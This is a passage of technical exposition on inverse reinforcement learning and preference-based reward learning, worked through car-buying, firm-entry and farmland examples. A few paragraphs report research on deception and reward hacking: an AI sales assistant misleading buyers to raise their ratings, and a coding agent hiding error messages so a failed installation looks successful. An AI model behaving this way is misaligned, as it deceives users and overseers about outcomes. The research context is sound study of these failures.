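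Training people has practical limits. In a follow-up, participants learned a score in one game and then had to apply it in another. For one of the scores, the training had no apparent effect on their preferences in the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this may be because the procedure was too tiring. A company whose raters move between programming, medical questions and poetry would face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

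If the training does work, the choice of score involves a trade-off. When people judge only the reward inside a clip, their judgments leave out anticipated value, so the learner gets the immediate reward it needs to plan for itself. But they have to ignore consequences they can foresee, and may find it unnatural to prefer the car that is about to hit a wall. People who judge by regret can use their knowledge of what good behaviour looks like, but the learner then inherits their mistakes about how the world works.

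The third experiment also suggests that raters may differ partly because they understand the question differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier findings that people change their answers when they believe they are training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it what they consider proper behaviour. A rater who would enjoy a rude joke might mark it down for this reason. The rating would then reflect how the rater expects it to affect the system's later behaviour, which the clip does not show.

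### Judging before and after the consequences

Anticipated value in a rating depends on the rater's beliefs, which an AI system can influence. The buyer in the earlier example was wrongly certain that the durable car would run, so she valued the purchase at 8 instead of 4.4. If an AI sales assistant had made her certain and she rated its advice before driving away, misleading her would have raised its score by 3.6 without improving the car. Training on such ratings rewards the assistant for making customers optimistic.

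One remedy is to ask for the rating later, when the clip includes more of the consequences. More of the score then comes from reward the person has actually received, and less from V(s_T). In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed a version that doesn't require waiting, called hindsight simulation, in which the rater sees a simulated outcome of following the advice before judging it. In their tests, which included shopping advice, training on ratings given in advance could make users more satisfied with the advice while leaving them worse off, and training on hindsight ratings served users better. A simulation still has to stop somewhere, so ratings of advice about a pension or a career would still consist largely of anticipated value.

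Raters may also see only part of what has already happened, a problem Leon Lang and colleagues analysed in 2024. Marklund and Van Roy explain that this can encourage a system to produce behaviour that looks good in the part people see while the rest goes badly. For example, a coding agent could hide its error messages so that a failed installation looks successful. Lang and colleagues also describe how a system can give up some real performance to make its good work more visible.

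A rater who sees only part of a clip must guess both the reward inside it and the value of what follows. Marklund and Van Roy's theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the reward depends only on states the person can observe. Lang and colleagues found that if a learning algorithm is given exactly what each rater saw and how they infer the rest, it can sometimes recover the total reward of each course of events up to a constant. In other cases, several answers remain possible no matter how many comparisons people make.

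## Wrong predictions when anticipated value is mistaken for reward

If nothing changes at the dealer's, an observer can confuse a buyer who wants to drive with one who only enjoys buying and still forecast next year's sales correctly. Every reward function that fits the records predicts the same choices as long as people's beliefs, their discount factor and the consequences of each action stay the same. Under the softmax rule, these reward functions also rank every possible plan in the same order, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, so an assistant could use any of them to find the best plan.

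### When thieves take half the cars

Suppose thieves start stealing half of all new cars, durable and cheap alike, before the owners can drive them, and every buyer knows it. For the buyer who wants to drive, the action values become

Q(durable) = −10 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = −1

Q(cheap) = −4 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 12 = 1.4

She now buys the durable car 8 per cent of the time instead of 77, because theft halves the anticipated value of both cars and the durable car loses more, having had more to begin with. She prefers the cheap car whenever more than one in six cars is stolen. The second buyer receives all his reward before he leaves the showroom, so his action values are still 8 and 6.8 and he still buys the durable car 77 per cent of the time.

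An assistant that mistakes her for him will recommend the durable car, which is now worth 2.4 less to her than the cheap one. If it mistakes him for her, it will recommend the cheap car, which is worth 1.2 less to him than the durable one.

Other reward functions that fit last year's sales give different forecasts. The imaginary buyer who gets 98 from buying the durable car and −100 from driving it would now buy it almost every time, because it might be stolen before he has to drive it. In general, the new gap in action value is 1.2 − 0.45 × (value of owning the durable car − value of owning the cheap one). The sales records don't constrain that difference in value, so they are compatible with any forecast between 0 and 100 per cent.

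### Rewards for actions and rewards for transitions

So far the reward has depended on the state and the action, but many researchers also let it depend on the next state and write it r(s,a,s'). In this form, potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s), using the actual next state instead of an average over the possible ones. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) prove in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that this leaves softmax choices unchanged. Whatever the probabilities of the next states, the shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences between their values stay the same.

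We can check this with the car thefts. As before, the potential is 20 for owning the durable car, 12 for owning the cheap one and 0 otherwise, including for someone whose car has gone. Shaping the first buyer's rewards gives

buying the durable car and keeping it: −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8

buying the durable car and losing it: −10 + 0 = −10

buying the cheap car and keeping it: −4 + 0.9 × 12 = 6.8

buying the cheap car and losing it: −4 + 0 = −4

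Driving either car then gives 0. If thieves take half the cars, the averages are −1 for the durable car and 1.4 for the cheap one, which equal her action values. The shaped reward correctly predicts that she will buy the durable car 8 per cent of the time.

The averaged form, r(s,a), lacks this protection because it depends on the probabilities used to compute it. Before the thefts, buyers always kept their cars, so the averages were 8 and 6.8. The 8 for buying the durable car combined 18 that depended on keeping it with −10 that did not. An observer who stored only the averages cannot separate out the 18 and halve it to account for the thefts. Shaping is therefore harmless under new dynamics (new probabilities of what follows each action) only if the observer keeps a separate reward for each transition or recalculates the average.

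The observer still can't tell the two buyers apart when rewards are written on transitions. In this form, the second buyer gets 8 from buying the durable car whether he keeps it or loses it. The two reward functions agree on every transition in last year's records and differ only on thefts, which had never happened. Skalse and Abate call this change S'-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the average for each action the same. In a longer work, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they argue that models with rewards only on states and actions miss this part of the structure. Distinguishing redistribution from shaping is useful because shaping remains harmless under new dynamics, while redistribution may not.

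A new discount factor has the reverse effect. If the first buyer's γ dropped to 0.5, her action values would be 0 and 2, and she would buy the durable car 12 per cent of the time. The rewards shaped with γ = 0.9 would still give values of 8 and 6.8, and so a prediction of 77 per cent, even in the transition form. For the durable car, shaping added 18 at the purchase and subtracted 20 from driving, but the new γ discounts that 20 to 10.

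### Which forecasts survive

Economists call a prediction about changed circumstances a counterfactual. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which counterfactuals are the same for every reward function that fits the observed choices. They assume the observer knows the discount factor and the distribution of the unseen influences.

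Their test relies on the fact that, for any two actions, all the fitting reward functions agree on how much more a person would get in total by always taking one than by always taking the other. If the new choices depend only on such differences and on amounts the observer knows, the split between immediate reward and anticipated value doesn't matter. The table shows the results for common changes.

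| Change | Do all fitting reward functions predict the same choices? |
|---|---|
| Add a known amount to the reward for an action | Yes |
| Multiply every reward by the same number | Yes |
| Remove an action and leave the rest as it was | Yes |
| Change the reward for some actions by a percentage | No |
| Give one group another group's reward for a single action | No |
| Add a new action | Only if its reward and consequences are suitable combinations of those of existing actions |
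| Change what follows each action | Only under restrictive conditions |

The difference between the first and fourth rows is easy to overlook because a price cut can be described either way. Suppose the dealer takes 10 per cent, or 1, off the price of the durable car. Adding 1 to the reward for buying it raises the gap to 2.2 under either buyer's reward function, so an observer using either one predicts that sales will rise to 90 per cent. But an observer who uses the second buyer's reward function and reduces the 8 by 10 per cent, to 7.2, gets a gap of only 0.4 and predicts that the discount will cut sales to 60 per cent.

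Even when the records are enough to predict what people will do, they may not be enough to predict how much better or worse off people will be. Someone whose two options are worth 8 and 6.8 chooses exactly like someone whose options are worth −8 and −9.2. Doubling all their rewards changes both people's choices in the same way, but makes the first better off and the second worse off. The effect of adding a known amount can again be predicted. For example, a subsidy of 1 on the durable car raises the state value at the dealer's by 0.84 for both buyers. But a city can't use the sales records to decide how much to spend on stopping car thieves, because the thefts lower the first buyer's state value from 8.26 to 1.49 and leave the second buyer's unchanged.

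### A subsidy that seems to backfire

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a firm they invented so that they would know its true rewards. In each period the firm decides whether to be active in a market where demand is high, medium or low. Entering costs 9, staying costs 5.5 a period, and leaving earns a scrap value of 10. The discount factor is 0.95. Researchers can usually observe a firm's prices and sales but rarely these three amounts, so they commonly set either the scrap value or the fixed cost of staying to zero to get an estimate.

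Both shortcuts amount to potential shaping. Setting the scrap value to zero is the same as assigning a potential of 10 to being in the market. The reward for entering then becomes −9 + 0.95 × 10 = 0.5, as if the firm were paid to enter. Setting the fixed cost to zero is the same as assigning a potential of −110, which raises the entry cost to 113.5 and the scrap value to 120. The original rewards and both altered versions fit the firm's behaviour perfectly.

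The next table shows what they predict for a firm outside a medium-demand market when the government subsidises entry, first by a fixed amount of 0.9 and then by 10 per cent of the entry cost. The two subsidies are equal at the true entry cost.

| | True rewards | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Chance of entry, no subsidy | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
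| Chance of entry, subsidy of 0.9 | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Chance of entry, subsidy of 10 per cent | 90.3% | 87.3% | 99.8% |
| Change in the firm's value, subsidy of 10 per cent | 5.4 | −0.3 | 88.8 |

When the scrap value is set to zero, the entry cost is negative, so taking 10 per cent off it makes entry slightly less attractive and the subsidy works as a tax. When the fixed cost is set to zero, the entry cost is inflated, and 10 per cent of it is more than twelve times the real subsidy. The firm would then make money by repeatedly entering and leaving. The model predicts that a firm already in the medium market would stay only 0.4 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 70 per cent.

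Kalouptsidi and colleagues also made demand less persistent, which changes what the firm can expect. All three versions predicted the same response, although such forecasts usually fail when the dynamics change. The firm cannot influence demand, and the researchers knew its operating profit at each level of demand from prices and quantities. The unknown costs did not depend on demand, so the change affected only the part of the reward that the researchers knew. Such forecasts are common in applied work, and they are sound if the assumed form of the reward is correct.

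### Fertiliser and farmland

The same problem appeared when Kalouptsidi and colleagues used real records of American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. They estimated the model once with the unobserved costs and benefits of not planting set to zero, as in earlier work. They also estimated it using the sale prices of fields as a measure of state value, which made that assumption unnecessary.

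Both estimates imply that if the returns to crops rose permanently by 10 per cent, the area planted would eventually grow by about 5.7 per cent. That change affects only a part of the reward that can be determined from the records. The two estimates give opposite predictions for a change designed to resemble a tax on fertiliser. Resting a field for a year lets the soil recover and saves fertiliser, so one would expect the tax to reduce planting. Planting falls under the second estimate but rises under the first. In the first estimate, planting costs on average $722 an acre straight after a crop and $2,584 after a year's rest, which makes resting the land look harmful. In the second, it costs $1,229 straight after a crop and $1,119 after a year's rest.

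A statistical test rejected the assumption behind the first estimate. The second estimate assumes that a field sells for what it is worth to its owner. When researchers have no sale prices, they can still report the full range of forecasts allowed by the reward functions that fit the records. The records determine a single forecast for only a narrow set of counterfactuals, so Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues develop methods for finding this range in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

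### Swapping one car tax for another

The Danish forecast described at the start concerns a much larger change. In *Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles*, Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of the whole car market to nearly 39 million observations of car ownership in Denmark. In their simulations, lowering the registration tax on new cars could by itself raise total tax revenue. Combining that cut with a higher fuel tax would improve welfare, revenue and emissions, as mentioned earlier, and Danes would own more and newer cars but drive less.

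Rawat and Rust compare such simulations to crash tests because a government can use them to test a policy before it takes effect. The result depends on how the model divides a car's value between immediate reward and anticipated value. People pay the registration tax when they buy the car and the fuel tax over the following years, so the reform moves part of the cost from immediate reward to anticipated value.

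The prediction for the first car buyer depends on the discount factor, γ. Suppose the earlier fuel tax, which takes 2 off next period's reward from driving the durable car, comes with a cut of 1 in the tax on buying it. With γ = 0.9, the gap in action value changes by 1 − 1.8, to 0.4, so she buys the durable car 60 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.5, and immediate rewards adjusted to fit the same past sales, the two tax changes cancel and she still buys it 77 per cent of the time. Both changes are known amounts, which the earlier table lists as safe, but that table takes the discount factor as given.

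The forecast in *Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles* also includes effects that this calculation leaves out. When new cars become cheaper, used cars lose value, so owners must expect a lower resale price. Drivers can avoid some of the fuel tax by driving less, and how much less they drive depends on how much they value driving. The welfare gain is the hardest part to check. If buyers respond weakly to fuel costs because they don't think about them, as some of the American evidence suggests, then a model that treats the weak response as a considered preference will misjudge how the tax affects them.

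### A slightly wrong discount factor

These examples compared reward functions that fit under the correct model of the person, but an observer may also start from a wrong model. Skalse and Abate ask how wrong the inferred reward can be if the observer assumes a discount factor or dynamics slightly different from the true ones. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all plans in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart, as are almost all pairs.

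They prove that an observer with the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics has no guarantee of getting closer than 0.5, however small the error, as long as actions have some effect on what happens next.

In the car example, a tiny error can do this. Suppose the first buyer's γ is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. One reward function that fits under this assumption gives 1,788 for buying the durable car and −2,000 for driving it, so the car is worth 1,788 − 0.89 × 2,000 = 8. It gives 6.8 for buying the cheap car and 0 for driving it, so that car is worth 6.8. If an assistant plans with these rewards and the correct γ, the durable car is worth 1,788 − 1,800 = −12, and the assistant recommends the cheap one. A small mistake about theft can have the same effect. If the observer believes that no cars are stolen, the reward for losing one can be anything, say −2,000. If thieves actually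 take one durable car in a hundred, the durable car's value falls by about 20.

Both examples need enormous rewards that nearly cancel. If the observer had assumed the correct rewards for driving, 20 and 12, the same error in γ would have changed the gap only from 1.2 to 1.28. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. They suggest restricting the reward functions the observer considers, though the restriction must not exclude the true one. Large values can also build up from modest rewards over a long period. A car that gives 20 every month forever is worth 2,000 with γ = 0.99, but only 1,000 with γ = 0.98.

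Misjudging the amount of noise in people's choices does no such damage, because it only rescales the inferred reward. But Skalse and Abate prove that a small error in the choice frequencies can lead to a large error in the inferred reward under the softmax rule, or any other rule in which choices vary smoothly with reward. For example, someone who buys the durable car 50.1 per cent of the time and someone who buys it 49.9 per cent of the time have opposite preferences, but their records look almost the same. Each would lose only 0.004 by getting the wrong car, yet the distance between their rewards is the largest possible, because it measures losses relative to the most that each person has at stake.

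### When a means becomes an end

In the examples so far, an observer or a learning program could treat something a person wanted for its consequences as something they wanted for itself. Queen captures show this clearly because the reward in chess is known, and Rawat and Rust give it as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. If capturing the opponent's queen typically raises a player's chance of winning from 50 to 90 per cent, and the rest of the games are losses, the capture raises the expected final reward from 0 to 0.8.

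A program that watches the player could infer that the player gets a reward of 0.8 for taking a queen and no reward or penalty for the game's result. This explanation works as long as captures lead to wins. When taking the queen would allow checkmate on the next move, the player declines because the capture now has an anticipated value of −1. The program, acting on the reward it inferred, takes the queen and loses. It might also help its opponent promote pawns to queens so that it could capture them.

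This can happen even if the program fits the records without error. If a means and its end always occur together, attributing the reward to either one fits the records equally well. The assistant that keeps ordering salad after its user's blood pressure has come down has made the same mistake of treating the means as the end.

The queen example is an argument about what could happen. Nobody needs to infer the reward in chess, and Rawat and Rust note that programs given the true reward have surpassed the best human players by playing against themselves. The car thefts are also hypothetical and come from a calculation. Skalse and Abate's theorems show only that bad cases exist.

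Systems trained on real preferences provide only a little evidence. Marklund and Van Roy's reading of Christiano and colleagues' experiments suggests that learned rewards include the value of means, but not that the systems pursued those means at the expense of the end. The delivery van's early failures in Knox and colleagues' game don't settle this either, because comparing only clips of equal length was probably a major cause of them.

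The farmland study is the clearest case with real choices, because two estimates from the same records gave opposite forecasts. The study did not check either forecast against the effects of an actual fertiliser tax. Skalse and Abate cite experiments on wrong models of behaviour more generally, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues ran in 2021 using many models from behavioural psychology. In those experiments, a wrong model could produce large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate, which the worst-case theorems do not guarantee.

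## Evidence that separates reward from anticipated value

The car thefts in the last section made two buyers with identical records behave differently. An observer who sees the dealer's sales before and after the thefts can therefore tell which kind of buyer is in the showroom.

### Choices before and after a change

Let d be the immediate reward for buying the durable car minus the immediate reward for buying the cheap one, and let m be the same difference for driving them. Before the thefts, customers buy the durable car 77 per cent of the time, so the gap in action value is 1.2. Suppose the share falls to 8 per cent once thieves take half of all cars. The gap is then −2.4. The thefts put only the later reward at risk, so

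d + γm = 1.2

d + 0.5γm = −2.4

Subtracting gives γm = 7.2 and d = −6, so these customers want to drive. If the share had stayed at 77 per cent, the equations would have given γm = 0 and d = 1.2, which describes customers who enjoy only the purchase itself.

The observer can get this far without knowing the discount factor γ, but needs it to find m, which is 8 if γ is 0.9 and 14.4 if γ is 0.5. Both pairs of values predict the same sales at any other theft rate. They predict different sales under the fuel tax, which lowers the payoff from next period's driving by a known 2, because the tax's effect on today's choice is 2γ.

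The calculation assumes that buyers know the theft rate. If they believe that thieves take only a quarter of all cars, the share falls to 35 per cent, a gap of −0.6. An observer who uses the true rate of one half will conclude that γm is 3.6 and d is −2.4, and so underestimate how much these people want to drive.

The dealer's customers may also differ from one another. If half of them want to drive and half enjoy buying, thefts lower the overall share who choose the durable car from 77 to 43 per cent. An observer who treats them as one typical customer will infer a γm of about 3.0 and a d of about −1.8, which fit neither group. A further change could expose the error. If thieves took every car, the observer would predict a share of 14 per cent, but the real share would be 39 per cent. Records that follow each person through the change avoid the problem.

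### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the observer has complete choice probabilities from two environments in which people have the same reward function. The environments may differ in what follows each action, in the discount factor, or in both, and the observer knows these. The earlier formula for the reward holds in each environment, and since the reward is the same, the two expressions must be equal:

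log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s')] = log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s')]

Only the state values V₁ and V₂ are unknown. With n states and k actions there are n × k equations and 2n unknowns, so two actions may be enough. If the environments differ sufficiently, the equations determine the reward up to a constant, which choices cannot reveal. If no reward satisfies all the equations, an assumption is wrong, perhaps the assumption that people's wants stayed the same.

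Cao and colleagues stated their condition for "sufficiently" in a form that is hard to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) restates it as a count of independent equations, none of which follows from the others. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when there are 2n − 1 of them. This count, the rank of the system, depends only on the dynamics and the discount factors, so an observer can calculate it before recording any choices and find out whether the planned comparison could work.

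Because thieves took durable and cheap cars at the same rate, the two sets of records gave only the difference between the rewards for driving them. Unequal theft rates can reveal each reward. Suppose that in a third town thieves take one durable car in ten and no cheap ones, and the durable car's share there is 35 per cent. The gap has fallen by 1.8, which must be a tenth of the discounted reward for driving the durable car. That reward is therefore 18, and the cheap car's is 18 − 7.2 = 10.8. Without the third town, the observer could still predict sales at any theft rate that is the same for both cars. Rolland and colleagues give a general condition under which an observer can predict the best behaviour in a particular new environment without being able to determine the reward.

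An observer can also compare two people with different discount factors instead of two environments. Suppose one customer has a γ of 0.9 and buys the durable car 77 per cent of the time, while another has the same rewards but a γ of 0.5 and buys it 12 per cent of the time. Then d + 0.9m = 1.2 and d + 0.5m = −2, so m is 8 and d is −6. This comparison gives m itself, but only if the observer knows both discount factors. If the factors were 0.9 and 0.8, the same choices would imply that m is 32 and d is −27.6. The comparison also assumes that patient and impatient people enjoy the same things, which is doubtful for cars, since someone who plans far ahead may also enjoy a durable one more.

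Some parts of a reward stay hidden however many environments the observer compares. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem that includes an exogenous variable, one that changes regardless of what the person does, such as the weather or the stock market. Someone may love sunny days, but if nothing they do affects the weather, they get that pleasure whichever action they choose. Adding it to the reward therefore changes none of their choices in any environment with the same kind of weather. An observer can still forecast those choices without knowing about this pleasure, but it would matter to an assistant helping the person decide which city to move to, because that decision affects how much sun they get.

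### Nearly identical environments

The rank condition assumes exact choice probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example in which the condition holds but is useless in practice. A person gets a reward of 0 in the first of two states and 1 in the second. In one environment, every action leads to the first state with probability 3/4, so the person has no reason to prefer any action. In the other, every action leads there with probability 1/4, except one action in the first state that makes returning there slightly more likely.

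The rank condition holds however small this influence is. If the influence is one percentage point, the person takes that action 49.8 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite reward takes it 50.2 per cent of the time. An observer would need tens of thousands of choices to tell them apart. Confusing them is a serious mistake if the observer then builds a machine for a third environment, where the machine can choose to stay in the second state, because a machine trained on the opposite reward will tend to leave the state the person likes.

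Each equation for d and γm in the car example describes a straight line of values that fit one set of records, and the answer lies where the two lines cross. A small error in either line moves the crossing point only a little if the lines cross at a wide angle, but a long way if they are almost parallel, which explains the difficulty. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the corresponding angle between environments with many states. They prove that if the inferred reward explains the behaviour in both environments to within some error, its error in any new environment is at most proportional to that error divided by the squared sine of half the angle. Halving a small angle therefore roughly quadruples the bound.

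From the dealer's records of ten thousand visits before the thefts and ten thousand after, the observer can estimate γm with a standard error of about 0.09 if thieves take half of all cars. If they take only one car in a hundred, the standard error is 3.3, almost half the true value of 7.2. If they took every car, the standard error would be about 0.20, higher than when they take half, because so few people would buy the durable car.

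Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the idea on a simulated grid where wind can push a walker one cell too far. They inferred a reward from two simulated experts, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, and then used it in a south wind. When the wind was stronger, the two training environments differed more, and the inferred reward worked better in the south wind.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward inferred from records of only one environment works almost as well in another with nearly the same dynamics, if the possible reward functions are not too far apart. The limit on the size of rewards excludes the extreme cases that Skalse and Abate found, in which a tiny error in the dynamics ruined the inferred reward. However, the constants in both of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantees can be very large, especially for people who look far ahead or whose choices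 vary little.

### Choosing which environment to watch

An observer who can choose the next environment should pick one where the expert's behaviour would reveal what earlier demonstrations left uncertain about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for this. The observer first watches an expert in every available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. For each environment, the program then calculates which parts of the reward would affect behaviour there and compares this with how well the earlier demonstrations already determine those parts. The observer gets the next demonstration in the environment where there is most left to learn.

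The researchers tested this on randomly generated problems with 20 states and five actions. The program could choose among ten environments and received 100 demonstrations in all. They then used each inferred reward in 1,000 new environments and recorded the worst shortfall from the best possible behaviour. The table gives these shortfalls in hundredths of a unit of total reward.

| How the program learned | Ten training environments that differ evenly | Ten that differ unevenly |
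|---|---|---|
| Reward inferred from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour copied from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Reward inferred from all ten in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward inferred from chosen environments, after a first round of turns | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Reward inferred from chosen environments from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |

The top two rows bear on a common argument for inverse reinforcement learning, that a reward carries over to new circumstances better than a record of behaviour does. When the program learned from only one environment, inferring the reward did worse than copying the expert. Inferring the reward did better once the program saw the same preferences acted on in different environments. Choosing those environments carefully made little difference when all ten were about equally informative, but it helped a good deal when a few of them were unusual.

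In a second test, the expert walked through mazes to reach one of three goals with different rewards. When the program chose from 100 mazes, it learned as much from 20 demonstrations as from 100 when it took the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert that can't reach a goal wanders at random, and from this the program can infer that the expert has no preference among the ordinary cells. Similarly, when a later reward is out of reach, people's choices show what they want for its own sake.

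The experts in these tests were simulations that followed the softmax rule exactly, and the program was given the amount of noise in their choices. Villin and colleagues also prove that no amount of data removes the error from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. This last limit may be the most important with people, because an observer can't change their circumstances, such as whether they have a car, as easily as the walls of a maze.

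### Actions with a known payoff

If the environment never changes, the observer can still separate immediate reward from anticipated value by knowing the reward of one anchor action in every state. As the section on car purchases showed, those rewards determine all the others for a given discount factor.

Suppose the owners in the car example can sell instead of driving, and nothing happens after a sale. The durable car sells for 18 and the cheap one for 11, in the same units as the other rewards. Owners of the durable car drive it 88 per cent of the time, so driving it is worth 2 more than selling it, or 20. Owners of the cheap car drive it 73 per cent of the time, so driving it is worth 1 more than selling it, or 12. Including the benefit of being able to choose, owning the durable car is worth 20.13 and owning the cheap one 12.31.

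The observer can now work backwards to the showroom, where the durable car's 74 per cent share implies a gap of 1.03. Anticipated value accounts for 0.9 × (20.13 − 12.31), or 7.03 when calculated from unrounded figures, so the purchase itself must account for −6. The buyer who doesn't care about driving would reveal this by selling the car at once.

This all assumes that the sale price is the whole reward for selling. If selling the durable car also causes its owner trouble and regret equivalent to 3, the true reward is 15, and owners who drive 88 per cent of the time value driving at 17. An observer who relies on the price will estimate the value of driving at 20 and underestimate the reward for buying the car by 2.7. These wrong values will still fit the owners' choices perfectly. Rawat and Rust warn about this problem, which also led to the farmland study's opposite forecasts for a fertiliser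 tax.

Setting the anchor's reward to zero, as in the study of serial fiction where the anchor was quitting the story, carries the same risk. A reader who quits will do something else with the time. If that is always worth 5, setting it to zero makes the inferred reward for each chapter too low by (1 − γ) × 5, or 0.5 when γ is 0.9. The error is the same for every chapter that leads to another one, so comparisons between those chapters are still correct. If the value of the alternative changes over time, those comparisons can be wrong too. For example, in the month before exams, readers have more pressing things to do, and the observer would conclude that the chapters published that month were worse.

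### Setting an action value to zero

Li and colleagues make an assumption that looks similar but is different. Their method learns a plan from recorded human choices. It first finds the action values that best explain the choices. Next, it subtracts from each action value the discounted value of the state that followed, and fits a reward function to what remains. It then searches for the plan with the highest total reward, subtracting a penalty wherever the records are too sparse to be reliable. They prove that the resulting plan comes close to the best plan even if the records cover only the situations that the best plan leads to.

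Choices don't determine the level of the action values, so Li and colleagues assume that some action has Q = 0 in every state. They say this does not affect the rest of their analysis. An ordinary anchor fixes an action's immediate reward, whereas this assumption fixes the sum of its immediate reward and anticipated value. If the anticipated value is positive, the immediate reward must be equally negative.

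Li and colleagues' theorems are correct for people who satisfy the assumption. For anyone else, imposing it amounts to potential shaping, with the true value of the chosen action as the potential. This shaping would be harmless if the method planned with the person's own discount factor, but they let the person discount the future, while they judge the final plan by its undiscounted total.

The first car buyer shows how this can go wrong. If her γ is 0.5, the action values are 0 for the durable car and 2 for the cheap one. Without discounting, the durable car is better for her, with a total of −10 + 20 = 10 against −4 + 12 = 8. Setting the action values of buying the cheap car and of driving (an owner's only action) to zero gives an inferred reward of −2 for buying the durable car and 0 for everything else. A planner that adds up these rewards will recommend the cheap car, because they represent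 her impatience as a dislike of durable cars.

### Fixing an average instead of an action

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that an observer can separate reward from anticipated value even when no single action has a known reward. The observer needs to know the probability μ(a|s) of each action a in state s under some way of acting, and the average immediate reward g(s) which that way of acting yields in each state. An anchor action is the special case in which μ gives the same action probability 1 in every state.

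The method starts from the logarithm of the choice probabilities, which explains the choices without any foresight, and corrects it in two steps. Write Q̄(s) for the average of Q(s,a) when the actions follow μ. The observer solves

Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[Q̄(s')]

and then computes

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Q̄(s) + g(s)

Here Q is only a tool for the calculation, not the person's action value. In the original car example, suppose a survey finds that customers at the dealer's have an average immediate reward of −8.61 on the day they buy, but doesn't record which car they bought. It also finds that drivers of the durable car get 20 and drivers of the cheap one get 12. If we take the customers' own behaviour as μ, the formulas give a reward of −10 for buying the durable car and −4 for buying the cheap one, which are correct for the first buyer.

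One realistic use is in medicine, where a hospital may have old records of how patients did under standard care, which supply the average, and separate records of doctors' decisions without outcomes. The study simulated this combination of data in a problem with 20 actions. With 5,000 sequences of outcomes, the average squared error in the estimated reward was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for a version of the method that used an anchor action instead of the average. With 100 sequences, the two were about equally accurate.

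An anchor action can also be too rare to be useful. DeepPQR, which Sinong Geng and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns part of its answer only from records of people taking the anchor action. When the simulation went from five actions to 40 with the same total number of records, the anchor records fell from about 6,400 to 800, and DeepPQR's squared error rose above 4. The newer method also learns from what followed the other actions, and its error stayed below 0.5.

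In all these simulations the anchor's reward was in fact zero and the outcome records were unbiased, so the results concern precision and cannot show whether such assumptions hold for people. But the observer can check how much a forecast depends on them with little extra computation. Once the observer has estimated the choice probabilities, trying another anchor or another average means repeating only the second half of the calculation. If a forecast changes a great deal, it depends more on the assumption than on the records.

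### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another approach restricts the form of the reward. If the immediate reward depends only on the state, then all actions in a state have the same one, and only anticipated value can explain why a person prefers one of them:

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ × (average V after a − average V after b)

The choices then directly measure how much better one future is than another. This fits someone walking to a destination, who cares where they are but hardly cares which way they turned.

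The restriction doesn't suit the car buyers, who pay different prices. If the observer assumes that every purchase gives the same immediate reward, d is 0 and m must be 1.2/0.9, or about 1.33. The observer then forecasts that 65 per cent of customers will buy the durable car in the case of the thefts, but the true figure is 8 per cent for one buyer and 77 per cent for the other. The observer could make the restriction hold by redefining the state "owning a durable car" as "owning a durable car and having just paid for it", but the reward for that state would then combine the price with the driving.

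Unlike most anchors, this restriction can be inconsistent with the records. The right-hand side of the equation does not depend on the state the person was in when they chose. If first-time customers choose the durable car 77 per cent of the time, people trading in an old car must choose it equally often, provided the choice leads both groups to the same states. Cao and colleagues derive the general test, which is whether a single set of state values can explain the choices in every state.

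Passing the test does not guarantee a unique answer. Someone who chooses a breakfast each morning and a dinner each evening compares breakfasts only with breakfasts and dinners only with dinners. Adding the same amount to the reward for every breakfast changes none of these choices, so an observer can't tell which meal matters more to them. Cao and colleagues prove that when each action has only one possible outcome, the choices determine the reward up to a constant exactly when all the states are connected by a chain in which each link is a choice between two states. They were correcting a similar condition by Justin Fu and colleagues, who had not stated precisely which actions it required.

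Fu and colleagues needed the condition for adversarial IRL, which learns the reward and a potential in separate neural networks. In 2018 they tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The program learned a reward from an ant that ran forwards. The researchers then disabled and shrank two of its legs and trained the altered ant on the learned reward. When the reward could depend only on the state, the ant found a new way to move forwards, though it did less well than one trained on the true reward. When the reward could also depend on the action, the ant failed to move forwards. The restriction suits this task because running forwards is defined by the body's movement, whichever joint produces it.

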